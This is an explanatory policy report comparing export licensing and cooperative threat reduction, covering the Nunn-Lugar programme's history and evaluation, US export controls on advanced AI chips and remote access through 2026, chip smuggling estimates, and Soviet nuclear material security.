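# Cooperative Security Programmes and Export Licensing for Dual-Use Technology and AI Chips

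## Two ways to stop dangerous technology from spreading

Governments use export licensing and cooperative security programmes to keep dangerous technology away from people who might misuse it. Under export licensing, a company needs its government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Under a cooperative security programme, one government gives another money, equipment or training, with the recipient's consent, to guard or destroy dangerous items the recipient already holds, or to find civilian work for the people who know how to make them. Most of the experience with both tools comes from the Cold War and its aftermath. People now also debate using them to protect the specialised chips that train AI models and the models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

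### The basic terms

Dual-use technology means goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of such technology, gives the example of a titanium-coated pump in its regulations. The pump may be designed to move propellant in a missile, but it can also move other corrosive fluids. The European Union's definition, as summarized on its legal database EUR-Lex, explicitly includes software and technology. Banning all trade in dual-use technology would stop a great deal of harmless business, so governments consider who is buying it and for what purpose.

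An export licence is government permission, often with conditions, to send a controlled item to a named recipient abroad. US licences can also cover re-export, which means sending the item from the first foreign country to another. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the Commerce Department has said that shipments of advanced chips to five countries will require licences, with an exception for some US-based companies.

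Diversion means moving an exported item to a place, user or use that the exporting state did not authorise. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) describes an alleged case. On 8 December 2026, US prosecutors accused a Chinese national of using his own companies to hide that orders for servers with Nvidia chips came from customers in China. The real servers had allegedly gone to China by the time US inspectors arrived, and the inspectors saw replicas.

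*Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2016) describes a clear example of a cooperative security programme. In 1994 American and Kazakh officials removed more than half a ton of weapons-grade uranium from Kazakhstan, where it had been since the Soviet Union abandoned a submarine project. Nobody had applied to export the uranium, so no licensing office had a decision to make about it.

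### What each tool can reach

Licensing controls an item just before it leaves a state that controls the supply. That state can refuse a licence without the agreement of the buyer's government. Refusal works only while the buyer cannot get the same item elsewhere, so when several countries make it, they have to refuse together. Seventeen countries, including the United States, Japan and much of western Europe, coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which restricted strategic exports to a list of controlled countries until it disbanded on 31 March 1994. After an item has been exported, the exporting state can still forbid its re-export, but enforcement depends on what officials can find out and on what foreign authorities will do about it.

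Assistance applies to items and people already inside another state, so the donor needs that state's agreement. *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (Nikitin and Woolf, 2014) describes how this limited the United States in Syria. During the civil war, US officials feared that armed groups would obtain the government's chemical weapons, but securing the stockpile without the government's cooperation would probably have taken ground troops. The United States instead helped neighbouring countries strengthen their border controls. American money and technical help went towards destroying the stockpile only after September 2013, when the Syrian government decided to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

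### The Nunn-Lugar amendment

The best-known cooperative programme began as an emergency measure. In August 1991 plotters in Moscow tried to seize power from the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and held him for three days at Foros, in Crimea. The coup failed, but it was unclear who had controlled Soviet nuclear weapons during it. Sam Nunn, a Democratic US senator from Georgia, discussed this with Gorbachev in Moscow on 2 September. Nunn was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021), a research group that published a record of their talk.

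The Soviet Union had roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons. According to a September 1991 CIA paper, which Blanton and Savranskaya published after it was declassified, 3,429 strategic warheads (those for long-range missiles and bombers) were outside Russia, in republics that were about to become separate countries.

Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana, attached their proposal to a bill implementing a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The Senate passed the measure by 86 votes to 8, Congress gave it final approval in November 1991, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December. It allowed the Defense Department to spend $400 million from its existing budget to help the Soviet Union and its successors destroy weapons, transport and store them safely, and set up safeguards against their spread. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat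 Reduction Assistance* gives the measure's history.

Opponents called this foreign aid and wanted defence money spent on American defence. They also argued that money is interchangeable, so if Washington paid to take apart old Soviet missiles, Moscow could spend what it saved on new ones. Supporters answered that the United States would be, in Senator Joseph Biden's words, "assisting ourselves". Members of Congress have repeated this argument many times since. The objection about interchangeable money is sound where the recipient would have done the work anyway, but much weaker where the recipient could not or would not have paid. Russia was often in that position in the early 1990s. In July 1993, for example, its two main nuclear weapons centres did not pay their staff.

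Export licensing could not meet this danger. Western controls existed to keep Western technology out of Soviet hands, but the senators feared the "seizure, theft, sale or use" of warheads and weapons-grade uranium and plutonium that the Soviet Union had made itself. Licensing also depends on exporters applying for permission, which thieves would not do. The successor states could in principle have stopped smugglers at their borders, but those borders were new. According to a 1994 US embassy cable, which Blanton and Savranskaya reproduce in part, Soviet nuclear security had relied on secret police restrictions across the whole society and on the isolation of specialists and materials. Individual sites lacked the protective measures that American ones had. As the police state weakened, the uranium and plutonium lost much of their protection.

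American officials could not fly in and help lock up or dismantle the weapons as quickly as many in Congress had imagined. The United States could spend nothing in a successor state until the two governments had negotiated an "umbrella agreement" covering legal protection for American staff and customs treatment of the aid. The agencies in Washington also had to agree on a policy. Russian officials were suspicious. Yevgeny Primakov, head of the foreign intelligence service, wrote to President Boris Yeltsin in March 1992 that the Americans meant to inventory Russia's nuclear weapons and bring them under US control, though he also saw room for "mutually beneficial" agreements. Bush and Yeltsin signed the Russian umbrella agreement that June. The Defense Department spent little of the first $400 million in fiscal year 1992, so Congress extended the authority to spend it and added another $400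 million for 1993.

The Defense Department named the effort Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) in 1993. In the mid-1990s the Energy Department took over the budget for protecting nuclear materials, and the State Department took over research grants to former weapons scientists. Officials had set out to prevent chaos in one collapsing country, but they came to see the work as a way to keep weapons from terrorists, especially after September 2001, and later extended it to other parts of the world. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress authorised just over $1 billion for fiscal year 2012: $508.2 million for the Defense Department, about $450 million for Energy and about $75 million for State. Nikitin and Woolf put spending at around $1.65 billion in fiscal year 2013, including the Department of Homeland Security and projects outside the former Soviet Union.

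Russia let its umbrella agreement lapse the same year. By then it could pay for much of the work, and its officials no longer wanted American contractors inside sensitive military sites. Energy Department projects on nuclear materials continued under a different agreement, but joint work with the Russian defence ministry on missiles and warheads stopped.

### The two tools compared

| | Export licence | Cooperative security programme |
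|---|---|---|
| What it acts on | Goods, software and knowledge that have not yet left a supplier state | Weapons, materials, sites and people already in another state |
| Who pays | Exporters, in paperwork and lost sales; the licensing state, for staff and enforcement | Mainly the donor government; the host often contributes labour, sites or money |
| Whose consent it needs | None from the buyer's state, but other suppliers must refuse too if they sell the same thing | The host state's, first for the programme and often again for each site |
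| How fast it works | Quickly once a rule is in force, though only on future shipments | Slowly at first, because agreements and access come before any work |
| How it typically fails | Diversion through front companies; purchase from another supplier; production at home | The host refuses access, leaves equipment unused or ends the agreement |

Who pays for each approach has political consequences. Companies bear most of the cost of licensing, and it never appears in a budget. Congress must vote on funding for assistance every year, and each vote revives complaints about foreign aid. For fiscal year 1996, the Clinton administration asked for $371 million for Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), the House Armed Services Committee cut the figure to $200 million, and the two chambers settled on $300 million.

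### Outputs, outcomes and the missing counterfactual

An output is what a programme delivered, such as fences or grants. An outcome is the change in risk that the programme caused. CTR's outputs are easy to list, and officials kept a scorecard of them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022) includes the final version, from May 2013. By then the programme had helped deactivate 7,616 warheads, destroy 926 intercontinental missiles and improve security at 24 nuclear weapons storage sites. The same fact sheet credits the programme with civilian jobs for more than 22,000 former weapons scientists.

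The number of missiles destroyed is a close measure of the reduction in threat, because nobody can launch or sell a missile that workers have cut up. The amount of security equipment bought can be a much weaker measure of site security, because the equipment protects nothing until someone installs it. For example, the Defense Department bought 123 kilometres of perimeter fencing for Russian weapons stores. Russia's defence ministry said it would put up the fences itself but, according to the Congressional Research Service, reportedly made little progress.

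*Improving Metrics for the Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (National Academy of Sciences, 2012) recommends measures tied directly to a programme's objective, such as the number of missiles dismantled. Where none exists, evaluators must use a proxy, much as doctors use cholesterol levels to judge the risk of heart disease. For border security, the report suggests tracking changes in how often guards intercept smuggled goods. This is more informative than counting training manuals, but a rise in seizures could mean better guards or more smugglers. Any proxy depends on a theory of what causes the risk, and if the theory is wrong, the proxy can improve without any reduction in the danger.

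The effect of a programme is the difference between the risk with it and the risk without it. Even perfect measurements would cover only the first, because metrics, as the National Academy of Sciences committee put it, "cannot measure something that does not happen". Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which includes any thefts and sales that would have happened without the programme.

The most famous claim made for Nunn-Lugar has this difficulty. In December 1991 Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, said on television that if the Soviets kept control of 99 per cent of some 25,000 to 30,000 nuclear weapons, as many as 250 could still escape them. Blanton and Savranskaya treat this as a prediction, observe that no warhead leaked, and give much of the credit to Nunn-Lugar. But Cheney calculated the figure from an assumed success rate; he was not estimating what would have happened without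 American help. Other things also protected the warheads, including the decisions of Gorbachev and Yeltsin to pull the shorter-range weapons back to Russia and the work of the Russian officers who guarded them. The Defense Department also spent so little in fiscal year 1992 that its money can explain only a small part of why nothing leaked in those first months. The programme may well have prevented a disaster later in the decade, when Russian nuclear workers were desperate, but the absence of a disaster is weak evidence that it did.

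A hypothetical example shows how weak the evidence from a decade without thefts can be. Suppose a very successful programme cut the chance of a warhead theft from 5 per cent a year to 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a theft would be about 90 per cent with the programme (0.99¹⁰) and about 60 per cent without it (0.95¹⁰). A decade without thefts is therefore only one and a half times as likely with the programme, so someone who doubted its value at the start would have little reason to change their mind.

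The effect of licensing is also hard to measure. A licensing office can count its refusals, but a refusal lowers the risk only if the buyer doesn't then find another route. EconoTimes describes five US prosecutions over alleged attempts to move Nvidia equipment into China, but those five could represent most of the illegal trade or very little of it. Budgets are also hard to interpret. When spending on threat reduction fell after 2013, some officials took the decline as a sign that projects had finished, while critics saw a loss of interest.

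Evaluators use substitutes for the comparison they cannot make. They compare a site before and after an upgrade, scientists who received grants with scientists who did not, or countries that accepted help with countries that went without. The usual weakness is selection. As Nikitin and Woolf note, the agencies choose partner countries and projects according to the proliferation risk they see there, so the places that get help were different from the rest before any money arrived.

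## How export licensing works, with AI chips as the example

Suppose an American company wants to sell 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, built into servers, to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. The H100 is a chip for training and running AI models. Before shipping, the company has to work out how the law classifies the chips, where they are going, who will receive them and what the buyer will do with them. Any of these answers can mean it needs a licence.

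### Classifying the chip

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, and each entry has a code. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Exporters normally classify their own products, though they can ask BIS for a ruling.

The test for an AI chip is mostly arithmetic. It uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

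TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. These operations make up most of the computation in training or running a neural network. The formula has a 2 in it because it counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Datasheets usually count them separately too, so an exporter can multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Most AI chips can work at several bit lengths, and the highest score counts.

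The TPP rules use a chip's speed without "sparsity", a technique that lets the chip skip calculations when enough of the numbers are zero. Nvidia's datasheet figure for the H100, 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, assumes sparsity. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, gives the rate without it as 989.4 trillion, so the H100's score is 989.4 × 16, or about 15,800. The score is the same at 8 bits, because the chip does twice as many operations. The main threshold in 3A090 is 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. Chips that score between 1,600 and 4,800 can also fall under the entry if they pack a lot of performance into a small area. Without that provision, buyers could get round the threshold by combining larger numbers of smaller chips.

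### Destination, buyer and use

Exporters need a licence to send 3A090 chips to China and various other countries. Since 19 November 2026 these have included Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) attributes their inclusion to a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt in those five countries as long as they file monthly reports. The sale to the Malaysian operator therefore needs a licence, but an American cloud company that files the reports could equip a data centre in Malaysia without one.

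The buyer's nationality can trigger a licence requirement even when the destination does not. BIS requires a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the US list of arms-embargoed states. The list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Selling to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany therefore requires a licence. The requirement dates from 17 November 2023. After BIS stopped enforcing a later, broader rule, exporters had reason to doubt that the requirement still applied, but BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*). Exporters must also check the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign companies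 and institutions it considers a security risk.

Finally, the exporter has to consider what the chips are for. Since November 2026 it has needed a licence if it knows they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from arms-embargoed states or Macau access to more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. That is roughly 760 H100s, at 15,830 TPP each. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking.

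The table applies these tests to 1,000 H100s, or about 15.8 million TPP, assuming that nobody involved is on the Entity List.

| Buyer and use | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator in Malaysia, local customers | Yes | Destination |
| US cloud company in Malaysia, American customers | No, with monthly reports | Exemption for US companies |
| US cloud company in Malaysia, renting all 1,000 to a Chinese company | Yes | Use: the exemption covers only the destination test |
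| German subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | Buyer's parent |
| German operator, renting 500 to a Chinese company | No | 7.9 million TPP is under the threshold |

### Review, conditions and penalties

The company applies to BIS. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US programmes for Congress, describes the review that follows. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each review the application and recommend approving it, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, the case goes to the interagency Operating Committee, and a department that still objects can appeal to more senior officials and ultimately to the president.

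An application's chances depend largely on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", the exporter has to persuade reviewers to make an exception, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application with no presumption either way. Officials can also carry out a pre-licence check on the foreign buyer.

Approvals often come with conditions. A licence for the Malaysian sale might limit who can use the servers or forbid the operator from moving them to another site. The other departments put considerable effort into writing these conditions and often add them to licences for exports to China. BIS can later check that the servers are where they should be. The obligations also pass to whoever holds the chips. If the operator first served Malaysian banks and later wanted to rent 1,000 chips to a Chinese company, it would need permission for the change, even though it had no part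 in the original export.

Anyone who wilfully breaks these rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each violation. BIS can also impose civil fines without a criminal trial, and it can cut a company off from American exports altogether. For a data-centre operator that needs new chips every few years, losing its supply could well be worse than the fine.

Other supplier states have their own licensing systems and coordinate through four informal groups. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear items, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological ones, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced COCOM in 1996, covers conventional arms and most other dual-use technology. Members agree on common lists, but each government decides on its own licences. Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a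 member, so it is hard to agree there on anything aimed at Russia's partners, and the United States set its AI chip thresholds on its own.

### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

Most changes to the chip rules since 2022 closed a loophole in an earlier version. The first version, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), controlled advanced AI chips and also covered less advanced items if they were going into a supercomputer in China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes how this stopped Nvidia and its rival AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so an ordinary export rule would have missed many of them. BIS therefore relied on the "foreign direct product" principle,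 under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or software.

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by legally selling China the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the originals but had slower connections. In 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which brought both chips under control. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

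In December 2024 the bureau issued controls on memory chips and chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 companies and institutions to the Entity List, including some in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. In January 2025 it issued a rule for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A Chinese designer on the Entity List could order chips through a front company, and the foundry might not know what it was making. Under the new rule, a foundry must presume that any sufficiently advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless it has specific grounds to think otherwise.

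That same month, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the most ambitious of these measures, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, with wide exemptions for close allies, limits on how much computing power most other countries could import, and almost no access for arms-embargoed states. It also created the first control on model weights, under the code 4E091, which covered the most powerful "closed" models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights.

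The Diffusion Rule was based on the reasoning that smugglers and Chinese customers could obtain chips through any country without controls. But it also limited how much of an important technology most countries could have, and companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations for the next eighteen months, and exporters had to work out which parts of it restated older requirements that still applied.

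US policy towards China loosened for a time. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved applications to sell China the H200 and equivalent or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Exporters had to meet several conditions, including that the chip was already on sale in the United States.

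### The rule of November 2026

Renting was by then a well-known gap. BIS had said in a 2009 opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, because the customer received no goods. It confirmed this in 2014, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains in its account of both opinions. A Chinese company that could not import an A100, the H100's predecessor, could therefore rent one abroad. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List, did this through third parties. Cloud rental had become "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

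The House of Representatives passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over rented computing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described resistance from industry groups and from foreign governments, which were wary of giving Washington such broad power over an international service. BIS acted before the bill became law. Its interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026, ahead of the 60-day public comment period.

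The rule gets round the old opinion by regulating the chip, without claiming that renting it out is an export. BIS requires a licence to send the chip to a data centre that will rent too much computing power to certain customers, or to start using it that way later. This approach is less secure legally when the operator already has its chips and is exporting nothing. Operators that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", which would affect their next order of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also describes the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals as contestable.

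Data centres that are networked to work as one count together towards the 12,000,000 threshold, so operators cannot avoid it by dividing a cluster between two buildings. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that people see online, do not need a licence. BIS reviews other licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the main training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. A customer renting 758 chips continuously would need about five months to do the same (2,788,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 3,680 hours). A company just below the threshold could therefore train a model of that size, but it would struggle to keep up with developers that have tens of thousands of newer chips. It could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected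 operators. That would be awkward for training one large model, which needs fast links between chips, but would work well for running finished models or many small experiments.

The rule also affects governments. BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions and a lower standing in the US licensing system among the possible consequences. The rule also narrows the ways chip factories can show that an advanced chip is not a controlled AI chip. BIS took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

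### Model weights and the June 2026 withdrawals

The November rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, so developers no longer have to consider code 4E091 before sending a closed model's weights abroad. Yet five months earlier, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models, the government's most forceful use of those controls against AI models up to then. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, considers the withdrawal alongside an executive order from the same month. The order asked developers to show the government their best models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but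 the Lawfare analysis concludes that a licensing system exists in practice.

The episode is hard to reconcile with BIS's usual definition of an export. Wiley notes that the bureau had long held that no export takes place when a foreigner uses software on an American server without downloading any code. Most people use closed models this way, over the internet and without ever receiving the weights. If export powers can nevertheless take a model off the market, then the repeal of 4E091 removed a published test but left the underlying power in place. Developers may find that harder to plan around, because a published threshold tells them in advance whether a model is covered.

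### What the auditors found

GAO's June 2025 report is the most thorough recent review of BIS, the office that runs export licensing. Between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, BIS's budget roughly doubled, or rose by 52 per cent after inflation, and its funded positions increased from 403 to 585. But 104 of the 182 extra positions went to a new office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains, not export licensing. The branch that processes licences had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while the number of applications it handled each year rose by 53 per cent over roughly the same period, from 24,782 to 37,943.

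That is about 174 applications a year for each position, up from 114. Better software or simpler cases could explain some of the increase. Neither GAO nor BIS could tell how many people the work required. BIS had last made a long-term staffing plan for the whole bureau in 2016 and had stopped referring to it within about a year.

The reviewing departments also had trouble getting information. BIS handles applications on an unclassified system but sends them to the other departments through a classified one. It keeps its reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few staff in those departments can open. Energy Department officials said they did not always know such a report existed. Reviewers sometimes recommended denial only to start a formal dispute, because BIS then had to show the file to all the departments.

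Defense Department officials said BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the departments had agreed on them. BIS replied that it had kept conditions on two of them, and that those it removed from the other five either repeated the exporter's own promises or did not apply to the transaction. This may be true, and nothing in the audit shows that a dangerous export got through as a result. It is still worrying that defence officials learned of the changes only by chance, when they looked up old licences while reviewing new ones. The Commerce Department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including one to consult the other departments before changing their conditions.

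These findings concern the quality of the process, including its staffing and databases, and don't show whether the bureau stops the right sales. Since the audit, the bureau has also taken on five more countries and the customers of data centres worldwide, so its workload is probably higher now than when GAO measured it.

### How many chips reach China anyway

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so analysts have to estimate the total. They can scale up from known cases by guessing what share of the trade investigators detect, or they can start from sales to suspected companies and guess how many of those chips were passed on. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a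 median estimate of 140,000.

A current case shows why such ranges are so wide. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of those chips may have gone to China. If each chip, with its share of the server, cost $40,000, the deals would cover about 300,000 chips. Megaspeed would have diverted 15,000 chips if it passed on 5 per cent of them, and 150,000 if it passed on half. Changing that one assumption can move the total by as much as the median estimate for the whole of 2024.

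Smuggled chips are also only one source of China's computing power. Chinese companies bought H800s while that was legal, and they can rent chips abroad or buy processors from domestic makers such as Huawei. Since January 2026, American exporters have also been able to apply to send them H200s. A fall in smuggling after the H200 decision might therefore only mean that buyers had found an easier way to get the same computing power. The important measure is how far the controls reduce the total computing power available to Chinese developers, but estimates of that lack a counterfactual, as they do for Nunn-Lugar.

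Some buyers matter a lot even if they buy few chips. CSIS cites the Center for a New American Security's finding that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory obtained restricted chips despite being on a US blacklist. A weapons laboratory may need only a few hundred chips, so it could still get them even if export controls cut China's overall supply by half. Controls are better suited to limiting the very large clusters that developers use to train leading models, because each cluster takes tens of thousands of chips and is hard to assemble from small smuggled batches.

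### Whether the controls are worth it

The best evidence that the controls have an effect is the behaviour of Chinese companies. They have paid intermediaries, set up rentals abroad and taken legal risks to get American chips, which would make little sense if they could buy equally good ones at home. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. The controls on chipmaking equipment have also had effects. CSIS reports that one company admitted, after publishing its results, that trouble getting "bottleneck equipment" had stalled its operations.

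Sceptics can fairly point out that DeepSeek still built V3, using H800 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule. The company got a great deal out of limited hardware, and scarcity may have pushed it to do so. But this doesn't show that computing power is unimportant, because a developer with more chips can adopt the same efficient methods and use them on a larger scale. V3 is also weak evidence about the current rules, since BIS restricted the H800 in 2023.

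A more serious objection is that the controls help China's own chip industry. When Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, Huawei gains customers who would have preferred Nvidia's better chips, and it can use the revenue to fund its next design. China could end up with a complete supply chain that the US government cannot influence, while American firms lose sales. Supporters of selling the H200 to China make roughly this argument. They would rather Chinese developers depend on American hardware and software, even if that means letting them have good chips.

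But China was trying to replace foreign chips long before October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency part of its industrial strategy the following year. In 2025, after Washington had cleared Nvidia's weaker H20 chip for sale, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, so relaxing the controls does not necessarily bring back dependence. Alternatively, the controls had by then convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable, and relaxing them came too late. Both explanations are probably partly right. The controls most likely sped up a policy that China would have followed anyway, while the restrictions on equipment limit how quickly China can produce chips in quantity.

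The Institute for Security and Technology points out that H200 sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, which helps it develop better models. BIS now decides case by case whether a Chinese company can have H200s shipped to China, and also whether it can rent a thousand of them from an operator in Germany. Chips in China are much harder for the United States to inspect or take back than chips in Germany, so if the aim is to limit what Chinese developers can do, it makes little sense to be more generous about sales than about rentals.

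The loss of goodwill is easier to see, because governments complain openly. Their protests helped to end the Diffusion Rule before enforcement began. The November rule affects far fewer countries, but the five it names have a new grievance, since American cloud companies in Malaysia or Brazil can avoid a requirement that local competitors must meet. Defenders of the rule can say that the United States has better means of holding its own companies to account, and that diversion through Southeast Asia is a real problem. CSIS also describes a more attractive approach, in which the United States exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted similar controls themselves. But this works best with countries that make something China needs, since their controls are valuable enough to justify an exemption. Malaysia and Brazil do not make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce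 them. The United States wants their officials to notice and stop suspicious shipments, but an American licence requirement does not train or equip them to do so.

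## Securing weapons and materials where they are kept

Most of the early money for cooperative security programmes went to sites in the former Soviet Union. Much of the physical work there was simple. Getting American engineers into secret military sites was harder, and keeping their equipment working after they left was harder still.

### How a project runs

A project starts with the umbrella agreement, which lets the donor check how the host uses the equipment. The agreement also provides legal protections, which matter to companies working near rocket fuel or plutonium, and tax exemptions, which stop the host government from taking part of the donor's money in tax. An implementing agreement then sets out the kind and amount of help for a particular area of work, and the two sides amend it each year to add funds.

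Any of these steps can hold up the rest. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005), an audit of how the Defense Department managed CTR, reports that Russia took more than 18 months to sign an implementing agreement on warhead transport and security because it did not want to reveal the location of storage sites it planned to close.

Once they have access, specialists survey the site to learn what it holds, who can enter and how a thief might get the material out. In Russia, according to Nikitin and Woolf, the US Energy Department then improved security in two phases. In the first, called rapid upgrades, workers bricked up windows, fitted stronger doors and locks, and put barriers at the entrances. Full upgrades followed, adding sensors, central alarms, electronic entry controls and better positions for the guards.

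Detection and delay depend on each other. If guards need ten minutes to respond to an alarm, the doors and containers beyond the sensor must hold a thief for longer than that. Without an alarm, even a strong door only slows the thief down, because the guards don't know to come.

The donor also trains staff to operate and repair the system. It usually pays for spare parts and maintenance for some years before the host takes over the running costs.

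Other donors adopted similar terms. In 2002 the G-8 group of large economies set up a Global Partnership. The United States pledged $10 billion over ten years, and the other members pledged up to $10 billion more, including $2 billion from Russia for work on its own territory. Nikitin and Woolf put the total at $21 billion by 2014.

### Dismantling missiles, submarines and bombers

When the Soviet Union collapsed, it had nearly 1,400 land-based intercontinental missiles, 940 submarine-launched missiles and 162 heavy bombers. CTR first supplied cranes, cutting tools and vehicles, and later hired American companies to manage whole projects. By January 2013 it had helped eliminate 695 submarine-launched missiles, 492 submarine launch tubes, 692 launchers for land-based missiles and 155 bombers, as well as land-based intercontinental missiles.

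Nikitin and Woolf estimate that Congress provided about $2.4 billion for this work between fiscal years 1993 and 2014. Of this, $1.77 billion went to Russia, $593 million to Ukraine, and less than $70 million to Kazakhstan and Belarus combined. The total averages roughly $800,000 for each missile, launcher and bomber, though the work on a launch tube is very different from the work on a bomber.

The official scorecard lists about 7,600 warheads as "deactivated", meaning that Russia had taken them off their missiles and bombers but not necessarily dismantled them. A deactivated warhead needs guarding until it is dismantled, so CTR also paid to move warheads by rail to safer storage or to dismantlement plants, on up to 48 trains a year.

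The effect of the money probably varied by country. Russia had agreed to reduce its missile force under the START arms treaty, so it would have had to destroy many of these missiles eventually, and American help mainly made the work faster and more certain. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had to decide whether to give up nuclear weapons at all, and the promise of help contributed to their decision to do so. That contribution may have mattered more than destroying missiles in Russia.

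CTR spent roughly another $1 billion on destroying Russian chemical weapons, mostly on a plant at Shchuch'ye in western Siberia to destroy about 5,450 tonnes of nerve agent. The plant opened in March 2009, and Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The programme also helped destroy Albania's entire stock. It allocated $160 million for Syria, much of it to equip a ship, the Cape Ray, to destroy the chemicals outside the country.

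### Protecting and counting nuclear material

A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with at least 20 per cent of the isotope uranium-235. The former Soviet Union had about 600 tonnes of such material outside its warheads. The Energy Department's programme to protect it was called Material Protection, Control and Accounting. Protection means fences, alarms and guards. Control limits who can handle the material, and accounting means measuring the stock regularly to find out whether any has gone:

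Missing material = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

The result is rarely exactly zero, because scales are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes and equipment. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch institute near Moscow, took about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a little at a time, knowing that the institute wrote off small losses as normal. The police caught him by chance. More precise accounting might have stopped him, but a better fence would not have, because he was an employee who walked through the gate every day.

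Accounting improved more slowly. *The Lessons of U.S.-Russian Materials Security Cooperation* (Talmadge, 2005) cites a 1999 US National Research Council finding that physical protection had improved considerably, but almost all sites still had primitive accounting systems.

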